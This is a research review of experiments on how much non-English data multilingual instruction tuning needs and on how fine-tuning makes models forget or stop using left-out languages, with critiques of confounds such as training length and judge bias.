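The idea that a tiny share of non-English data is enough comes from an experiment by Shaham, Herzig and colleagues (2024) in *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality*. They took 4,640 English instructions with good responses and machine-translated them into Arabic, Chinese, Czech, Estonian, Finnish, Hebrew, Hindi, Italian, Russian, Spanish and Swahili. The base model was PaLM 2-S, a Google model pretrained on hundreds of languages. All twelve versions had the same content, so replacing an English example with its translation changed only the language of the training set.

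The score compares the tested model with a baseline model. In Hindi, for example, the baseline is tuned on all 4,640 examples in Hindi alone. Both models answer the same 617 test instructions in Hindi, and a larger PaLM 2 model judges each pair of answers twice, with the order reversed the second time. The tested model wins if the judge picks its answer both times and ties if the judge's choice changes with the order.

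score = 100 × (wins + ½ × ties) / 617

With 150 wins, 234 ties and 233 losses, the score would be about 43. A score of 50 means that the tested model is as good in Hindi as the Hindi specialist. The score only compares the two models, so a 50 in Swahili could mean that both are poor. Native speakers checked the specialists' answers in English, Spanish, Russian and Hebrew and found them strong, but nobody checked the Swahili ones.

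Tuning on a single language gave the model some ability in all the others. English transferred best on average, and Italian and Spanish were also consistently good. Hindi transferred worst, but the Hindi-only model still scored above 30 in 9 of the 11 other languages. A model can reach 30 by winning 30% of the comparisons and losing the rest, or by tying 60% and losing 40%.

Shaham and colleagues then replaced 1% of the English examples, about 40, with examples from the other eleven languages, three or four in each. This raised the average score in those languages substantially. Larger shares raised it further, while the English score fell as the English share shrank. When the examples were split equally, each language had fewer than 400. The resulting model still matched or beat the specialists in 8 of the 12 languages, although each specialist had trained on twelve times as much data in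 its language.

A second series of mixtures used only English, Arabic, Finnish, Italian, Russian and Swahili. Making 1% of the data non-English again improved the average across the five non-English languages. It also improved the average across Czech, Estonian, Hebrew, Hindi, Spanish and Chinese, which were in the pretraining data but not the instruction-tuning data.

Training ran for up to 2,000 steps of 128 examples each, so the model could see every example, including these forty, about 55 times. This repetition makes the result a little less surprising, but collecting examples is usually the expensive part, and repeating them costs a developer almost nothing extra.

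### Four languages, or the arrival of English?

Shaham and colleagues tested how many languages a mixture needs by dividing the same number of examples equally among one to six languages and evaluating on the six languages left out. The average score rose with each added language up to about four, where it nearly reached 50, and then levelled off.

The order in which they added the languages weakens this result. They used three sequences, starting with Finnish, Swahili and Italian respectively. English, the best single source of transfer, was in none of the one-language mixtures, one of the two-language mixtures, two of the three-language mixtures and all of the four-language mixtures. Italian was also in every mixture of four or more languages. One would therefore expect the same rise up to four languages, and the same plateau afterwards, if the model mostly needed some English and Italian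 and the number of languages had no effect.

Another test supports an effect of language diversity, at least for the step from one language to two. The twelve languages were paired at random, and a model tuned on half the data in each language of a pair was compared with the two models tuned on either language alone. The bilingual models generally did better in the remaining ten languages. So adding a second language probably helps, but the evidence that a fifth adds nothing is weak.

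Similarity between languages was a poor guide to which language to add. In a test with seven Slavic languages, Croatian and Czech improved Russian more than Serbian did, although Serbian shares the Cyrillic alphabet with Russian. Slovak and Czech speakers can largely understand each other, yet Slovak helped Czech less than the other Slavic languages did. The amount of pretraining text in a language was also only weakly correlated (0.22) with how well tuning on that language transferred. With about a dozen languages, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance, and a moderate effect also remains possible.

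All twelve main languages were among the fifty most common in PaLM 2's pretraining data. The experiment therefore shows how little instruction data a model needs in a language it has already learned in pretraining.

### What English alone can teach

When PaLM 2 was tuned on one language and prompted in others, 239 of 240 manually checked answers were in the language of the prompt. Models pretrained mostly on English are less reliable at this. Kew, Schottmann and Sennrich (2023), in *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots*, tuned Llama 2 on 3,200 English conversations and then replaced 200 of them at a time with conversations in Spanish, Russian, German, Chinese or French. GPT-3.5 graded the helpfulness of the answers on a six-point scale, and answers in the wrong language automatically received the lowest grade.

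The first 200 replacements, 6% of the data, produced most of the gain. Helpfulness rose significantly in languages with at least moderate coverage in pretraining, levelling off at about three training languages, but did not change in English. Languages in the tuning data did no better than similar ones outside it. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 generally needed only two languages. A second set of runs with machine-translated conversations gave the same results, so the gains did not come from more varied content. Kew and colleagues conclude that at least two languages are necessary and sufficient.

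Whether non-English data is necessary may depend on how the English tuning is done. Chirkova and Nikoulina (2024), in *Zero-shot cross-lingual transfer in instruction tuning of large language models*, tuned Llama-2-13B on 15,000 English instructions from the Dolly dataset, and it answered French, Portuguese and Russian prompts in the right language most of the time. Full fine-tuning worked at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, but at 10⁻⁴ the model overfitted to English and began mixing languages. After tuning on the 1,000 English examples of LIMA, a small curated set, the model did nearly as well in English but often failed to answer in the other languages. A random 1,000 examples from Dolly gave similar results, so the problem was the amount of data, not LIMA's content. Kew and colleagues used 3,200 conversations, which may have been too few for English-only tuning to work well.

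Fluent or native speakers rated the answers from 0 to 2. The "other" columns average French, Portuguese and Russian.

| Base model and tuning data | Helpful, English | Helpful, other | Factual, English | Factual, other | Right language, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B, 15,000 English | 1.77 | 1.35 | 1.80 | 1.46 | 1.87 |
| Llama-2-13B, 1,000 English | 1.60 | 0.94 | 1.83 | 1.16 | 1.27 |
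| Llama-2-13B, 15,000 English plus translations | 1.79 | 1.09 | 1.79 | 1.24 | 1.96 |
| Tower-7B, 15,000 English | 1.80 | 1.24 | 1.87 | 1.31 | 1.89 |
| Tower-7B, 15,000 English plus translations | 1.57 | 1.20 | 1.82 | 1.26 | 1.92 |

The main weakness of English-only tuning was factual accuracy. The model did well when asked in English to explain the rules of sports popular in the United States, but it often made up the rules in the other languages. Adding French, Portuguese and Russian translations to the tuning data made Llama answer in the right language more often, but its factual score in those languages fell from 1.46 to 1.24. Tower, a Llama 2 model with further pretraining on ten languages, was no more accurate.

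I would not read much into the fall, because each rating is based on 30 instructions per language and the translations came from an open translation model that makes mistakes. All runs also had the same number of steps, so the multilingual runs included less English training. The failure to improve is easier to believe, because it appears with both base models and a few thousand translated instructions contain few of the facts that the model gets wrong.

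Chirkova and Nikoulina also found that GPT-3.5, used as a judge, understated how much worse the English-tuned Llama-2-13B did in other languages. GPT-3.5 rated the helpfulness of its answers 1.88 in English and 1.72 in the other languages, a gap of 0.16, while the gap in human ratings was 0.42. GPT-3.5 especially overrated the non-English answers of the model tuned on LIMA, scoring them 1.52 where people gave 0.94, apparently because the answers were long. Kew and colleagues relied on the same judge, so part of the plateau they found might reflect what GPT-3.5 misses. The PaLM 2 judge in the forty-example experiment was closer to human opinion. It agreed with people 75% to 79.5% of the time in four languages, while two people agreed with each other 79% to 85% of the time.

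### The same budget, spread over nine languages

Another way to fix the budget is to hold computing time constant. In *Monolingual or Multilingual Instruction Tuning*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2024) translated the 52,000 Alpaca examples into eight languages and compared two training runs on this basis. One run used all 52,000 English examples. The other used 52,000 examples drawn at random from all nine languages, or nearly 6,000 per language.

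GPT-3.5 scored answers to 50 prompts in each test language, giving zero to any answer in the wrong language. The English-only models scored reasonably well in Spanish and French but usually did very badly in Bulgarian, Russian and Chinese. Training on the small mixture gave far more dependable results. Much of its advantage came from answering in the right language, since the English-only models lost by far the most points for wrong-language answers.

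With nine times the budget, a developer could tune a separate model for each language or one model on all 468,000 examples. When five base models of about 7 billion parameters were tuned with LoRA, the mixed model scored higher than the single-language model in 22 of 30 comparisons. The largest exception was LLaMA in Chinese, where the single-language model scored 118.5 out of 150 and the mixed model 95. Chen and colleagues count only two cases in which the single-language model was ahead, presumably ignoring small differences, but BLOOM's single-language model also led in English by 122 to 113.

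Full fine-tuning gave less clear results. On BLOOM, specialists generally beat the mixed model at the smallest sizes and at 7 billion parameters. In Bengali and Norwegian, which were absent from the tuning data, models tuned on the small mixture did better than those tuned on the full one. More data in nine languages seems to have fitted the models more closely to those languages, which is a reason not to train longer than necessary if users may write in others.

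### Adding languages in 220 runs

In all of these replacement experiments, other languages gained, possibly with some loss in English. In *English is Not All You Need*, Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026) instead kept all the English data and added data in other languages. They tuned five base models, Qwen-3 with 0.6, 1.7 and 8 billion parameters and Gemma-3 with 1 and 4 billion, on 22 mixtures of one to ten languages, separately for two tasks, for a total of 220 runs.

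The first task was school mathematics, with the reasoning written out. The second was API calling, in which the model reads a conversation and writes a call to a software function. The call counts as correct only if the function's name and all of its arguments match the reference exactly. Each language in a mixture contributed translations of the same examples, 10,000 for mathematics and about 3,000 for API calls. The test languages were English, Spanish, Japanese, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, which was not in any mixture.

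The table compares models tuned on English and one other language with models tuned on English alone. Gains are medians in percentage points.

| Tested in | Gain in API calls | Gain in mathematics | Bilingual model ahead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The added language | 9.27 | 8.4 | 87.5% | 73.9–94.5% |
| Other non-English languages | 3.38 | 1.6 | 74.4% | 67.1–80.5% |
| English | 0.88 | 3.4 | 75.0% | 59.8–85.8% |

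The added language gained most, but the other languages, including English, usually gained too. These smaller gains are hard to trust individually because the tests are small. A gain of 1.6 points on the 250-problem mathematics test is four more correct answers, and a gain of 0.88 points in API calling is three or four more correct calls out of 399.

The evidence is how often the bilingual models were ahead, and the intervals overstate its certainty. For English, they were ahead in 30 of 40 comparisons (75%). But there were only ten English-only models, one for each combination of task and base model, and each was the baseline for four bilingual models. If one English-only model scored low by chance, all four bilingual models compared with it could come out ahead.

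Training length is a more serious confound. The number of updates to a model's weights is

updates = examples per language × languages × passes / batch size

Each run could make up to six passes over its training data in batches of 512 examples. For mathematics, that allows about 117 updates with English alone, 234 with two languages and 1,170 with ten. For API calls, it allows about 35 with English alone and 70 with two. After 35 small updates, a model may still have more to learn from the English examples, and adding a translation of them allows another 35 updates.

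The translations contain no new problems, so new content can't explain the gains. Dhaliwal and colleagues also kept the checkpoint with the best validation score from each run and consider six passes enough for every model to converge. But they did not train an English-only model for twelve passes, and they leave a fixed training budget to future work. Without that comparison, the evidence that "English is not all you need" might partly reflect too little training of the English-only models. The gain in the added language is probably too large for this to explain alone, but the gain in English could easily disappear against an English-only model trained for longer.

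An experiment can avoid the problem by comparing added examples in other languages with the same number of added English examples. *Wisdom in Unity* (2026) includes such a control in a study of figurative language in proverbs. Studies of other tasks at least agree that training on more languages helps. *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?* (2025) trained models on English and up to seven other languages, and the first added language made by far the largest difference, whichever language it was. In *The Effect of Language Diversity When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Translation* (2025), which covers 132 translation directions, the models with the most varied training data translated best even between the languages that the narrower models had specialised in.

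### Up to ten languages, and Telugu

Accuracy generally rose or held steady as Dhaliwal and colleagues increased the number of training languages from two to ten. Bengali and Swahili gained most, while the high-resource languages levelled off. The only clear decline was in API calling with the smallest model, Qwen-3-0.6B. Its scores peaked with four training languages for high-resource test languages and five for low-resource ones, then fell slightly. The model may have too few parameters to learn more languages without losing accuracy on others.

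A regression over all the test results gives an idea of the size of these effects. It predicts accuracy from the task, the model and its size, whether the test language was in the training data, and √(L/10), where L is the number of training languages. The square root makes each new language count for less than the one before. The coefficient on this term is 0.053, so going from one language to ten is worth

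0.053 × (√1 − √0.1) ≈ 0.036

or about 3.6 points, of which the second language contributes 0.7. Having the test language itself in the mixture is worth 8.9 points. By this estimate, including a language that users need is worth more than twice as much as adding nine others. The interval for the diversity effect is also wide, with the coefficient anywhere from 0.018 to 0.089, and the extra training steps are part of it.

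Data in many other languages can sometimes replace data in the test language. For the larger models, Dhaliwal and colleagues compared a mixture of English and the test language with mixtures of four, six or nine languages that excluded the test language. In Spanish and Japanese, the six- and nine-language mixtures were never significantly worse. In Bengali and Swahili, even the nine-language mixtures never beat the mixture that included the test language, and they were significantly worse in 37.5% of cases. The remaining cases showed no significant difference, but a gap of several points can go undetected on a test of 250 problems.

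The gains in "other non-English languages" above include Telugu results. The published win rate there corresponds to 119 wins in 160 comparisons, and the total reaches 160 only if 40 of the comparisons are in Telugu. So transfer to a language outside every mixture is a minor part of the overall result. No model trained on Telugu, so the experiment can't show how far the Telugu results fell short of what direct training would have achieved. The results for Bengali and Swahili, the best available guide, suggest that adding some Telugu examples would have helped more than adding another European language.

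### Why the studies disagree about the number of languages

The experiment with the most languages found no sharp limit on how many are useful. In *How Many Languages Make Good Multilingual Instruction Tuning?*, Ji and Chen (2024) tuned 52 versions of BLOOM-7B1, a model pretrained on a broad set of languages. The first run used English, the second added Chinese, and each later run added one more language, mostly in alphabetical order. Every language contributed about 65,000 translations of the same examples. Average accuracy tended to keep rising well past a handful of languages on two of the three tests, choosing the likelier cause or effect and choosing the right ending to a story. It fluctuated on the third, identifying what a pronoun refers to.

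These gains did not extend to English and Chinese. On the pronoun test, accuracy in both languages was highest after tuning on English alone. Training also grew from roughly 770 updates with one language to about 8,000 with 52, even though Ji and Chen enlarged the batches to limit the increase. They trained on each mixture only once. Accuracy on all three tests dropped in the run that added Korean, but it did not drop in the same way with later mixtures that also contained Korean, so the drop was more likely due to chance in that run than to Korean.

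Ji and Chen conclude that common ancestry predicts transfer better than the number of languages does. For Swahili on the story test, accuracy had a correlation of 0.96 with ancestry and 0.56 with the number of languages. However, they computed ancestry by adding up the test language's similarity to every language in the mixture, including itself. Swahili was the 43rd language added, and Xhosa, its only fairly close relative in the set, was the last. The total would therefore have stayed almost flat for 42 runs and jumped when Swahili was added. The correlation of 0.96 probably reflects the benefit of training on Swahili, so it is weak evidence that related languages help.

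In *A Post-trainer's Guide to Multilingual Training Data*, Shimabucoro, Ustun and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of data instead of the number of languages. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and two of Cohere's Aya models on 10,000 English examples plus up to 5,000 in each of four other languages. For chat and summaries, scores levelled off at 200 to 400 examples per language. Mathematics needed about 13 times as many on the 7-billion-parameter Aya model. Scores in languages outside the mixture never fully caught up with scores in those it included.

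| Model tuned | What varied | Tests | Where the gains levelled off |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S | Languages, by replacement | Chat | About four languages |
| Llama 2 | Languages, by replacement | Chat | Two or three languages |
| Aya and Llama 3.1 | Examples in four added languages | Chat, summaries | 200 to 400 examples per language |
| Aya 7B | Examples in four added languages | Mathematics | About 13 times as many |
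| Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 | Languages, by addition | Mathematics, API calls | Early for high-resource languages, later for low-resource ones |
| BLOOM-7B1 | Languages, by addition | Multiple choice | No clear limit on two of three tests |

The task explains much of the difference. A chatbot that knows Italian but answers Italian questions in English only needs to learn which language to reply in, and a few hundred examples in any other language can be enough. Kew and colleagues suggest that tuning teaches the model to reply in the language of the prompt. Once it has learned this, adding a fifth language doesn't help it choose the right language. A word problem in Bengali is harder because the model has to understand the quantities and reason correctly in Bengali, and ten examples don't give it much practice.

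Multiple-choice tests fit the pattern less well. The model doesn't have to choose a language to answer in, and Kew and colleagues found no consistent benefit from multilingual tuning on two such tests. Ji and Chen did find a benefit, but they used 65,000 examples per language instead of 200, and that much data is enough to teach a model something about the language itself.

Pretraining also matters. PaLM 2 already answered in the right language after tuning on English, so adding languages could improve only the quality of its answers. Llama 2 had to be trained not to default to English, which made the second language look indispensable. BLOOM's pretraining data did not deliberately include Estonian, Italian or Thai, so the instruction data was its first substantial exposure to them. A longer list of training languages was more likely to include such languages, so it is unsurprising that it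 helped with them.

The answer depends partly on whether new data replaces existing examples or is added to them. Under replacement, each new language takes examples away from the rest, so at some point adding another language must do more harm than good. Under addition, more languages only make the training run longer. Ten languages did almost no harm in the 220 runs, which doesn't contradict the fall in English that Shaham and colleagues observed, because the English data shrank in their experiments but not in the 220 runs.

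For an ordinary chatbot in languages the base model knows well, a few hundred examples in each of several languages seem a reasonable start, and I see little in these results to justify tens of thousands. I would use several thousand per language for mathematics and similar tasks. I would also keep the English examples if there is enough computing time, since even a small share of replayed English can protect a model from forgetting in a later training stage. These amounts are for teaching helpfulness, and refusals may not transfer between languages as easily.

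### A language the model barely knows

Whether a small share of non-English data is enough depends on how much of the language was in the pretraining data, but the amount needed is surprisingly low. According to Kew and colleagues' figures, the least common language that benefited had around 200 million tokens in Llama 2's pretraining data, or 0.01% of the total. Multilingual tuning failed for Greek, Hindi and Icelandic, which had smaller, unknown amounts. Most answers in these languages were nonsense, though they looked convincing at first. The 70-billion-parameter model did better, but still poorly.

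Forty instructions, however they are chosen, can't make up for a lack of pretraining data in a language, because they are too few to supply the vocabulary, grammar and facts a model needs to hold a conversation. With the length limits that Shaham and colleagues used, their forty examples contained at most about 61,000 tokens across eleven languages. That is about 0.03 percent of the 200 million tokens Llama 2 was pretrained on in a single language for which the data was barely sufficient.

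Adding more languages to the mixture doesn't help a language that is left out, either. BLOOM was not trained on Quechua in pretraining or tuning, and its accuracy in Quechua stayed close to the base model's as the number of other languages rose to 52. Basque and Haitian Creole were in its pretraining data but not its tuning data. In those two languages, every kind of tuning beat the base model, but adding more languages did not significantly improve the results further. BLOOM usually improved in Estonian, Italian and Thai as soon as they joined the mixture, but each language had 65,000 examples, which is not a small fraction of the data.

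A developer can easily test how well a base model knows the target language by having it continue a few paragraphs in that language and asking a speaker to read the result. If the text makes sense, a small share of instructions will probably be enough to put that knowledge to use. If it doesn't, adding ordinary text in the language may be a better use of effort than adding more instructions, as it was for local knowledge in the Basque experiments.

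If the base model doesn't already know a language, a small share of tuning data in that language can make the failure harder to notice. A model tuned only on English might answer an Icelandic question in English, which many Icelanders could read. After multilingual tuning, Llama 2 answered in text that a language detector accepted as Icelandic, but most of it was meaningless.

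## Languages left out of fine-tuning: when they are forgotten

A developer who fine-tunes a multilingual model on five languages usually wants it to stay usable in the rest. Diverse training mixtures can improve performance in languages they leave out, but fine-tuning can also make it worse. In *Building Accurate Translation-Tailored LLMs with Language Aware Instruction Tuning*, Zan, Ding and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama on translation data that included no German-to-French examples. When they then asked it to translate German into French, 99.5% of the output was in the wrong language.

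Danni Liu and Jan Niehues tried to explain such conflicting results in *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025). They found that forgetting depends mainly on the amount of tuning data relative to the model's size and on how the user tells the model which language to write in. In some of their experiments, though, the model could apparently still write the language and had only stopped using it.

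### Translation as a test bed

A model that covers n languages can translate in n(n − 1) directions, which makes 90 for ten languages, and each direction has reference translations to score against. A language can also be missing from the tuning data in more than one way. Liu and Niehues tested three kinds of missing direction:

- In an unseen pair, both languages occur in the data but never together. The model trains on German–English and Czech–English, for example, and the test is German to Czech.
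- An unseen source is a language that the model translates from only in the test, such as Hebrew to English.
- An unseen target is a language that the model translates into only in the test, such as English to Hebrew.

They left out directions between two absent languages, which got much worse in early trials, so the published results omit the hardest case.

They compared five models. Two are versions of M2M-124, with 175 million and 615 million parameters, which only translate. The other three are general instruct models: Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion, and Llama-3-8B. The smaller dataset has 117,000 sentence pairs between English and Czech, German, Icelandic, Russian or Chinese, and leaves out Hebrew, Japanese and Ukrainian. The larger one has 54 million pairs between English and Javanese, Malay or Tagalog, and leaves out Indonesian.

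Each point in the results plot represents one translation direction, with its score before tuning on the horizontal axis and its score afterwards on the vertical axis. Points below the diagonal show forgetting, and points above it show improvement. Plotting each direction separately reveals collapses that gains in other directions could hide in an average. The scores are COMET, a neural measure that correlates well with human judgments, and BLEU, which counts the words and phrases shared with a reference translation.

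### Data size and model size

Most models forgot little on the smaller dataset but much more on the larger one, where M2M scored close to 0 BLEU in some directions. Because the two datasets also differ in languages and quality, Liu and Niehues tested the effect of size separately by drawing samples of 12,000, 120,000 and 1.2 million sentences per language pair from the larger one. Most scores barely changed with 12,000 sentences and began to fall with 120,000, mainly for translation into Indonesian. With 1.2 million, the forgetting was severe, though still milder than with the full dataset.

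Larger models forgot less in both the M2M and Qwen families. The M2M comparison better isolates the effect of size because both models used the same learning rate. Full fine-tuning of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen was unstable, so it was trained at a fifth of the small Qwen's learning rate, and a lower rate reduces forgetting by itself.

Liu and Niehues conclude that the relative scale of model and data is a primary cause of forgetting. The ratio in their experiments ranges from about one sentence pair for every three parameters, with the large dataset and the smallest M2M, to one for every 60,000, with the small dataset and the larger Qwen. But the experiments show the effects of more data and of a bigger model separately. To show that the ratio itself matters, they would have to enlarge both together and find that forgetting stays the same. More data also meant more training steps. A run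 that repeated the small sample for equally many steps would separate the effect of more data from that of longer training.

### Tags, instructions and the language they are written in

M2M identifies which language to write from a special tag placed before the sentence, while an instruct model gets an ordinary request to translate from one named language to another. After training on the large dataset, the 615-million-parameter M2M lost most of its ability to translate into Indonesian, while the similarly sized Qwen lost much less.

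The two models also differ in architecture. M2M has separate networks for reading and writing, while Qwen has one network for both. To find out which difference mattered, Liu and Niehues tuned Qwen again with M2M's tags in place of instructions. Qwen's average COMET score over four directions into Indonesian was 64.0 before tuning and 65.3 after tuning with instructions. It fell to 60.9 after tuning with tags, so Qwen's architecture did not protect it from forgetting.

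This is weaker evidence about forgetting than it seems. From English to Indonesian, the version with tags scored slightly above the untuned model (72.1 against 71.6), while the version with instructions reached 80.9, so the tags prevented an improvement rather than causing a loss. Qwen had also presumably never learned what an Indonesian tag meant, whereas M2M had learned it and then forgot it.

Llama's results on the small dataset were more surprising. It got better at translating into Hebrew, Japanese and Ukrainian, none of which it had seen in tuning, but worse at translating between languages it had seen.

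| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Trained directions | Unseen pair | Unseen source | Unseen target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET before tuning | 76.9 | 63.8 | 81.1 | 71.8 |
| COMET, tuned with English instructions | 81.4 | 57.2 | 82.8 | 79.6 |
| COMET, tuned with target-language instructions | 81.7 | 70.9 | 82.9 | 80.3 |
| Right language before tuning | 97.9% | 85.1% | 97.9% | 93.5% |
| Right language, English instructions | 96.7% | 22.1% | 98.4% | 94.1% |
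| Right language, target-language instructions | 97.5% | 82.0% | 98.5% | 95.1% |

Every German sentence in the tuning data has an English translation, so the model can ignore the instruction and learn that German input means English output. When the test asks for Czech, the model writes English. Writing the instructions in the target language raised the share of answers in the right language from 22.1% to 82.0% without reducing performance in the trained directions. This probably helps because it adds a stronger cue, since an instruction in Czech always came with a Czech answer in training.

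Liu and Niehues also tried alignment, an extra training objective that brings together the internal representations of a sentence and its translation. In the smallest M2M, ordinary tuning lowered the COMET score on unseen pairs from 60.5 to 53.0, and alignment turned that loss into a gain of more than 10 points. The larger M2M gained only 0.8 to 1.5 points over ordinary tuning. M2M's Indonesian still lost more than 10 points with alignment. On unseen target languages, Llama scored 80.3 with alignment, the same as with instructions in the target language. Liu and Niehues recommend trying the instructions first, which makes sense because translating one sentence of instruction takes almost no effort.

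On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, LoRA led to about as much forgetting as full fine-tuning. In Khelli and colleagues' separate experiment with 52 languages in sequence, a shared LoRA adapter didn't reduce forgetting either. However, *Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer using Prefix-Based Adaptation* (2025) reports that full fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 8B on English tasks harmed performance in other languages and that LoRA was the better choice. Liu and Niehues suggest that LoRA matters less for translation because the models can already translate, so their weights don't have to change much.

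### Choosing the wrong language, or losing the right one

A very low score for German-to-Czech translation can mean that the model has forgotten Czech, or that it produced a good translation in English instead. COMET does not clearly distinguish these cases. When nearly four in five of Llama's answers on unseen language pairs were in the wrong language, its COMET score fell by only about a tenth.

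BLEU allows a rough check. Let a be the share of answers in the right language and q the quality of those answers. If answers in the wrong language earn nothing,

score ≈ a × q

Before tuning, Llama's BLEU on unseen pairs was 10.9 with a = 0.851, so q was about 12.8. Tuning with English instructions lowered a to 0.221. With q unchanged, BLEU would have fallen to about 2.8, but it fell only to 4.4. The switch of language therefore more than explains the loss, and nothing here suggests that Llama's Czech or Russian got worse. (The check is rough because BLEU isn't a simple average, and names and numbers can earn a little credit even in the wrong language.)

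*Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) found the same failure in ordinary chat. It measured how often every line of a response was in the user's language. For Llama 3 70B Instruct, the rate was 46.0% on average and 31.0% in German, a language the model could surely write. The average for Llama 3.1 was 99.0%.

In *Language Confusion Gate*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked at the points where Qwen3-8B switched to the wrong language while translating. A token in the right language was among the model's three likeliest choices 99.29% of the time. They then trained a small add-on that blocks tokens from unwanted scripts without changing the model's weights. In a larger Qwen model, it cut the share of answers with stray Latin letters from 4.4% to 0.4%. The add-on only distinguishes groups of scripts, so it couldn't stop a model from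 writing English instead of Czech.

A developer can tell the two failures apart in three steps:

1. Run a language detector on the answers before and after tuning, and score the answers in the right language separately.
2. Repeat the test with an instruction in the target language or a few solved examples in the prompt. If the score returns to what the original model reaches with the same help, the ability survived.
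3. If it doesn't return, train the model briefly on a small set of examples in the language and test it on different ones. Do the same with a model that never knew the language. If the tuned model improves much faster, it had kept a good part of what it knew.

The prompt alone can strongly affect whether a model writes in the right language. In *A Paradigm Shift in Machine Translation*, Xu, Kim and colleagues (2023) found that Llama-2-13B, before they fine-tuned it, often wrote in the wrong language when translating out of English, and that a prompt in the target language or a single example largely fixed this. The first step therefore needs a measurement from before tuning, because otherwise a weakness the model already had could be mistaken for forgetting.

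The third step adapts an experiment by Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They pretrained a model on invented biographies of 100,000 people and trained it to answer questions about them. When they then began training it on 20,000 new people, accuracy on the original questions dropped from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. They retrained copies of the model on half of the original questions and tested them on the other half, whose answers the retraining did not supply. Accuracy returned to nearly 100%, and to 96% even in copies taken at the end of training on the new people. The model still stored the facts but had stopped using them to answer.

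A language is harder to test this way than a list of birthdays, because a model that sees a few hundred Hebrew sentences learns some Hebrew that helps with any other Hebrew sentence. The comparison with a model that never knew the language is meant to measure this effect.

The result can also depend on whether the test requires reading a language or writing it. Ahuja and Blevins (2026), in *Specializing Without Forgetting*, continued the pretraining of Gemma 3 4B on 32 languages and tested it on 22 related languages they had left out. Translation from the left-out languages into English rose from 31.8 to 51.3 on chrF, which counts shared character sequences, while translation from English into them hardly changed (34.4 to 34.6). In the trained languages, restoring six late layers to their original weights lowered translation by 18.5 points but changed reading comprehension by only 0.4, so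 a reading test could miss serious damage to a model's writing.

### Protecting English while adding a language

Adding a new language can also damage the old one. Yamaguchi, Morishita, Villavicencio and Aletras tested a remedy in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates*, published at the ACL conference in July 2026. They separately adapted the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2 Instruct, an open model trained mostly on English, to Nepali, Kyrgyz, Amharic, Hausa and Igbo. Each adapted model trained on 200 million tokens of ordinary text in its new language, with no instruction examples.

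Before training, their method, source-shielded updates, chooses which weights to freeze. It first runs 500 English instruction examples through the model and gives each weight θᵢⱼ the score |θᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖₂, where ‖Xⱼ‖₂ measures how active the weight's input was on those examples. Large weights with active inputs therefore score highest. Each column of a weight matrix holds all the weights attached to one input. The method adds up the scores in each column and freezes the half of the columns with the highest totals. Training on the new language updates everything else, including the token vectors and the output layer. For the smaller model, scoring took about 95 seconds on one processor.

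Full fine-tuning lowered English scores by an average of 20.3% in the 7B model and 22.3% in the 13B model. With shielding, the losses were 3.4% and 2.8%. These are relative changes averaged over eight tests that differ a great deal. The table gives some of the 7B results, averaged over the five languages. AdaLoRA is a variant of LoRA.

| Test | Original | Full fine-tuning | AdaLoRA | Shielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
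| English instructions (IFEval) | 0.675 | 0.456 | 0.669 | 0.669 |
| English chat (win rate, %) | 32.6 | 10.4 | 24.6 | 27.0 |
| English mathematics | 0.796 | 0.608 | 0.721 | 0.752 |
| English reading | 0.880 | 0.842 | 0.866 | 0.869 |
| New language, reading | 0.334 | 0.393 | 0.318 | 0.403 |
| Translation into the new language | 20.1 | 30.7 | 19.9 | 31.0 |

After full fine-tuning, the model still read English nearly as well as before, but its win rate in chat fell by two thirds. Part of that drop may again come from answers in the wrong language. Models trained with two rival methods that also update only some of the weights included another language in 6.4% and 16.9% of their answers to English prompts, compared with 1.0% for the shielded models. One of these rival models gave advice on caring for a wooden table that was half in Igbo. Models trained with AdaLoRA kept most of their English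 but learned almost nothing of the new languages.

The choice of columns matters. When Yamaguchi and colleagues froze a random half, scores on the chat and instruction tests fell by 18.2%, compared with 5.9% when they froze the half chosen by score. The 500 examples need not come from the model's own training data, since Alpaca worked about equally well in a test with Igbo. On the newer OLMo 3, also with Igbo, shielding cut the English loss from 5.9% to 1.1%, but it also reduced the gain in Igbo, from about 21% with full fine-tuning to 17.3%.

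The tests covered only English and the new language, so it's unclear whether a model shielded for English and adapted to Igbo would keep its French. It might, since the 7B model's programming score fell by 10.4% with shielding and 49.7% without it, even though the 500 examples were meant to protect English. A developer who cares about French could also include French examples among the 500, but that is untested.

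### From translation to instruction tuning

The wrong-language failure very likely extends to instruction tuning, because a model trained only on English answers can learn to write English whatever the prompt. This shortcut is even simpler than the one available in translation data. Chirkova and Nikoulina told a Llama 2 model tuned on English instructions to answer in French, Portuguese or German. The model did so 47% of the time when the request was in English and 79% when the request was in Russian. Instructions in the target language have a similar effect on translation. The learning rate matters in other tasks too. *Key ingredients for effective zero-shot cross-lingual knowledge transfer in generative tasks* (2024) reports that models tuned on English tasks at a high learning rate answered in English, and that a lower rate almost eliminated the problem.

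The finding on data size is less likely to apply to instruction tuning. In Chirkova and Nikoulina's experiments, more English instructions led to more answers in the right language, the reverse of the pattern in translation. Both results could be right, since instruction sets often have tens of thousands of examples and the translation models forgot little at that scale. An instruction set with millions of examples in a few languages might well cause the forgetting that Liu and Niehues saw. The comparison of tags with instructions matters only for translation systems, because chat models already take instructions.

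Including some data in the languages the model needs to retain should reduce forgetting on any task. In *TranslatePsy-AfriSLM* (2026), tuning on African languages worsened translation scores by 95.1% for Asian languages and 81.0% for European ones. Mixing in Asian and European data cut these losses to 16.8% and 6.7%, and the African languages gained almost exactly as much as before.

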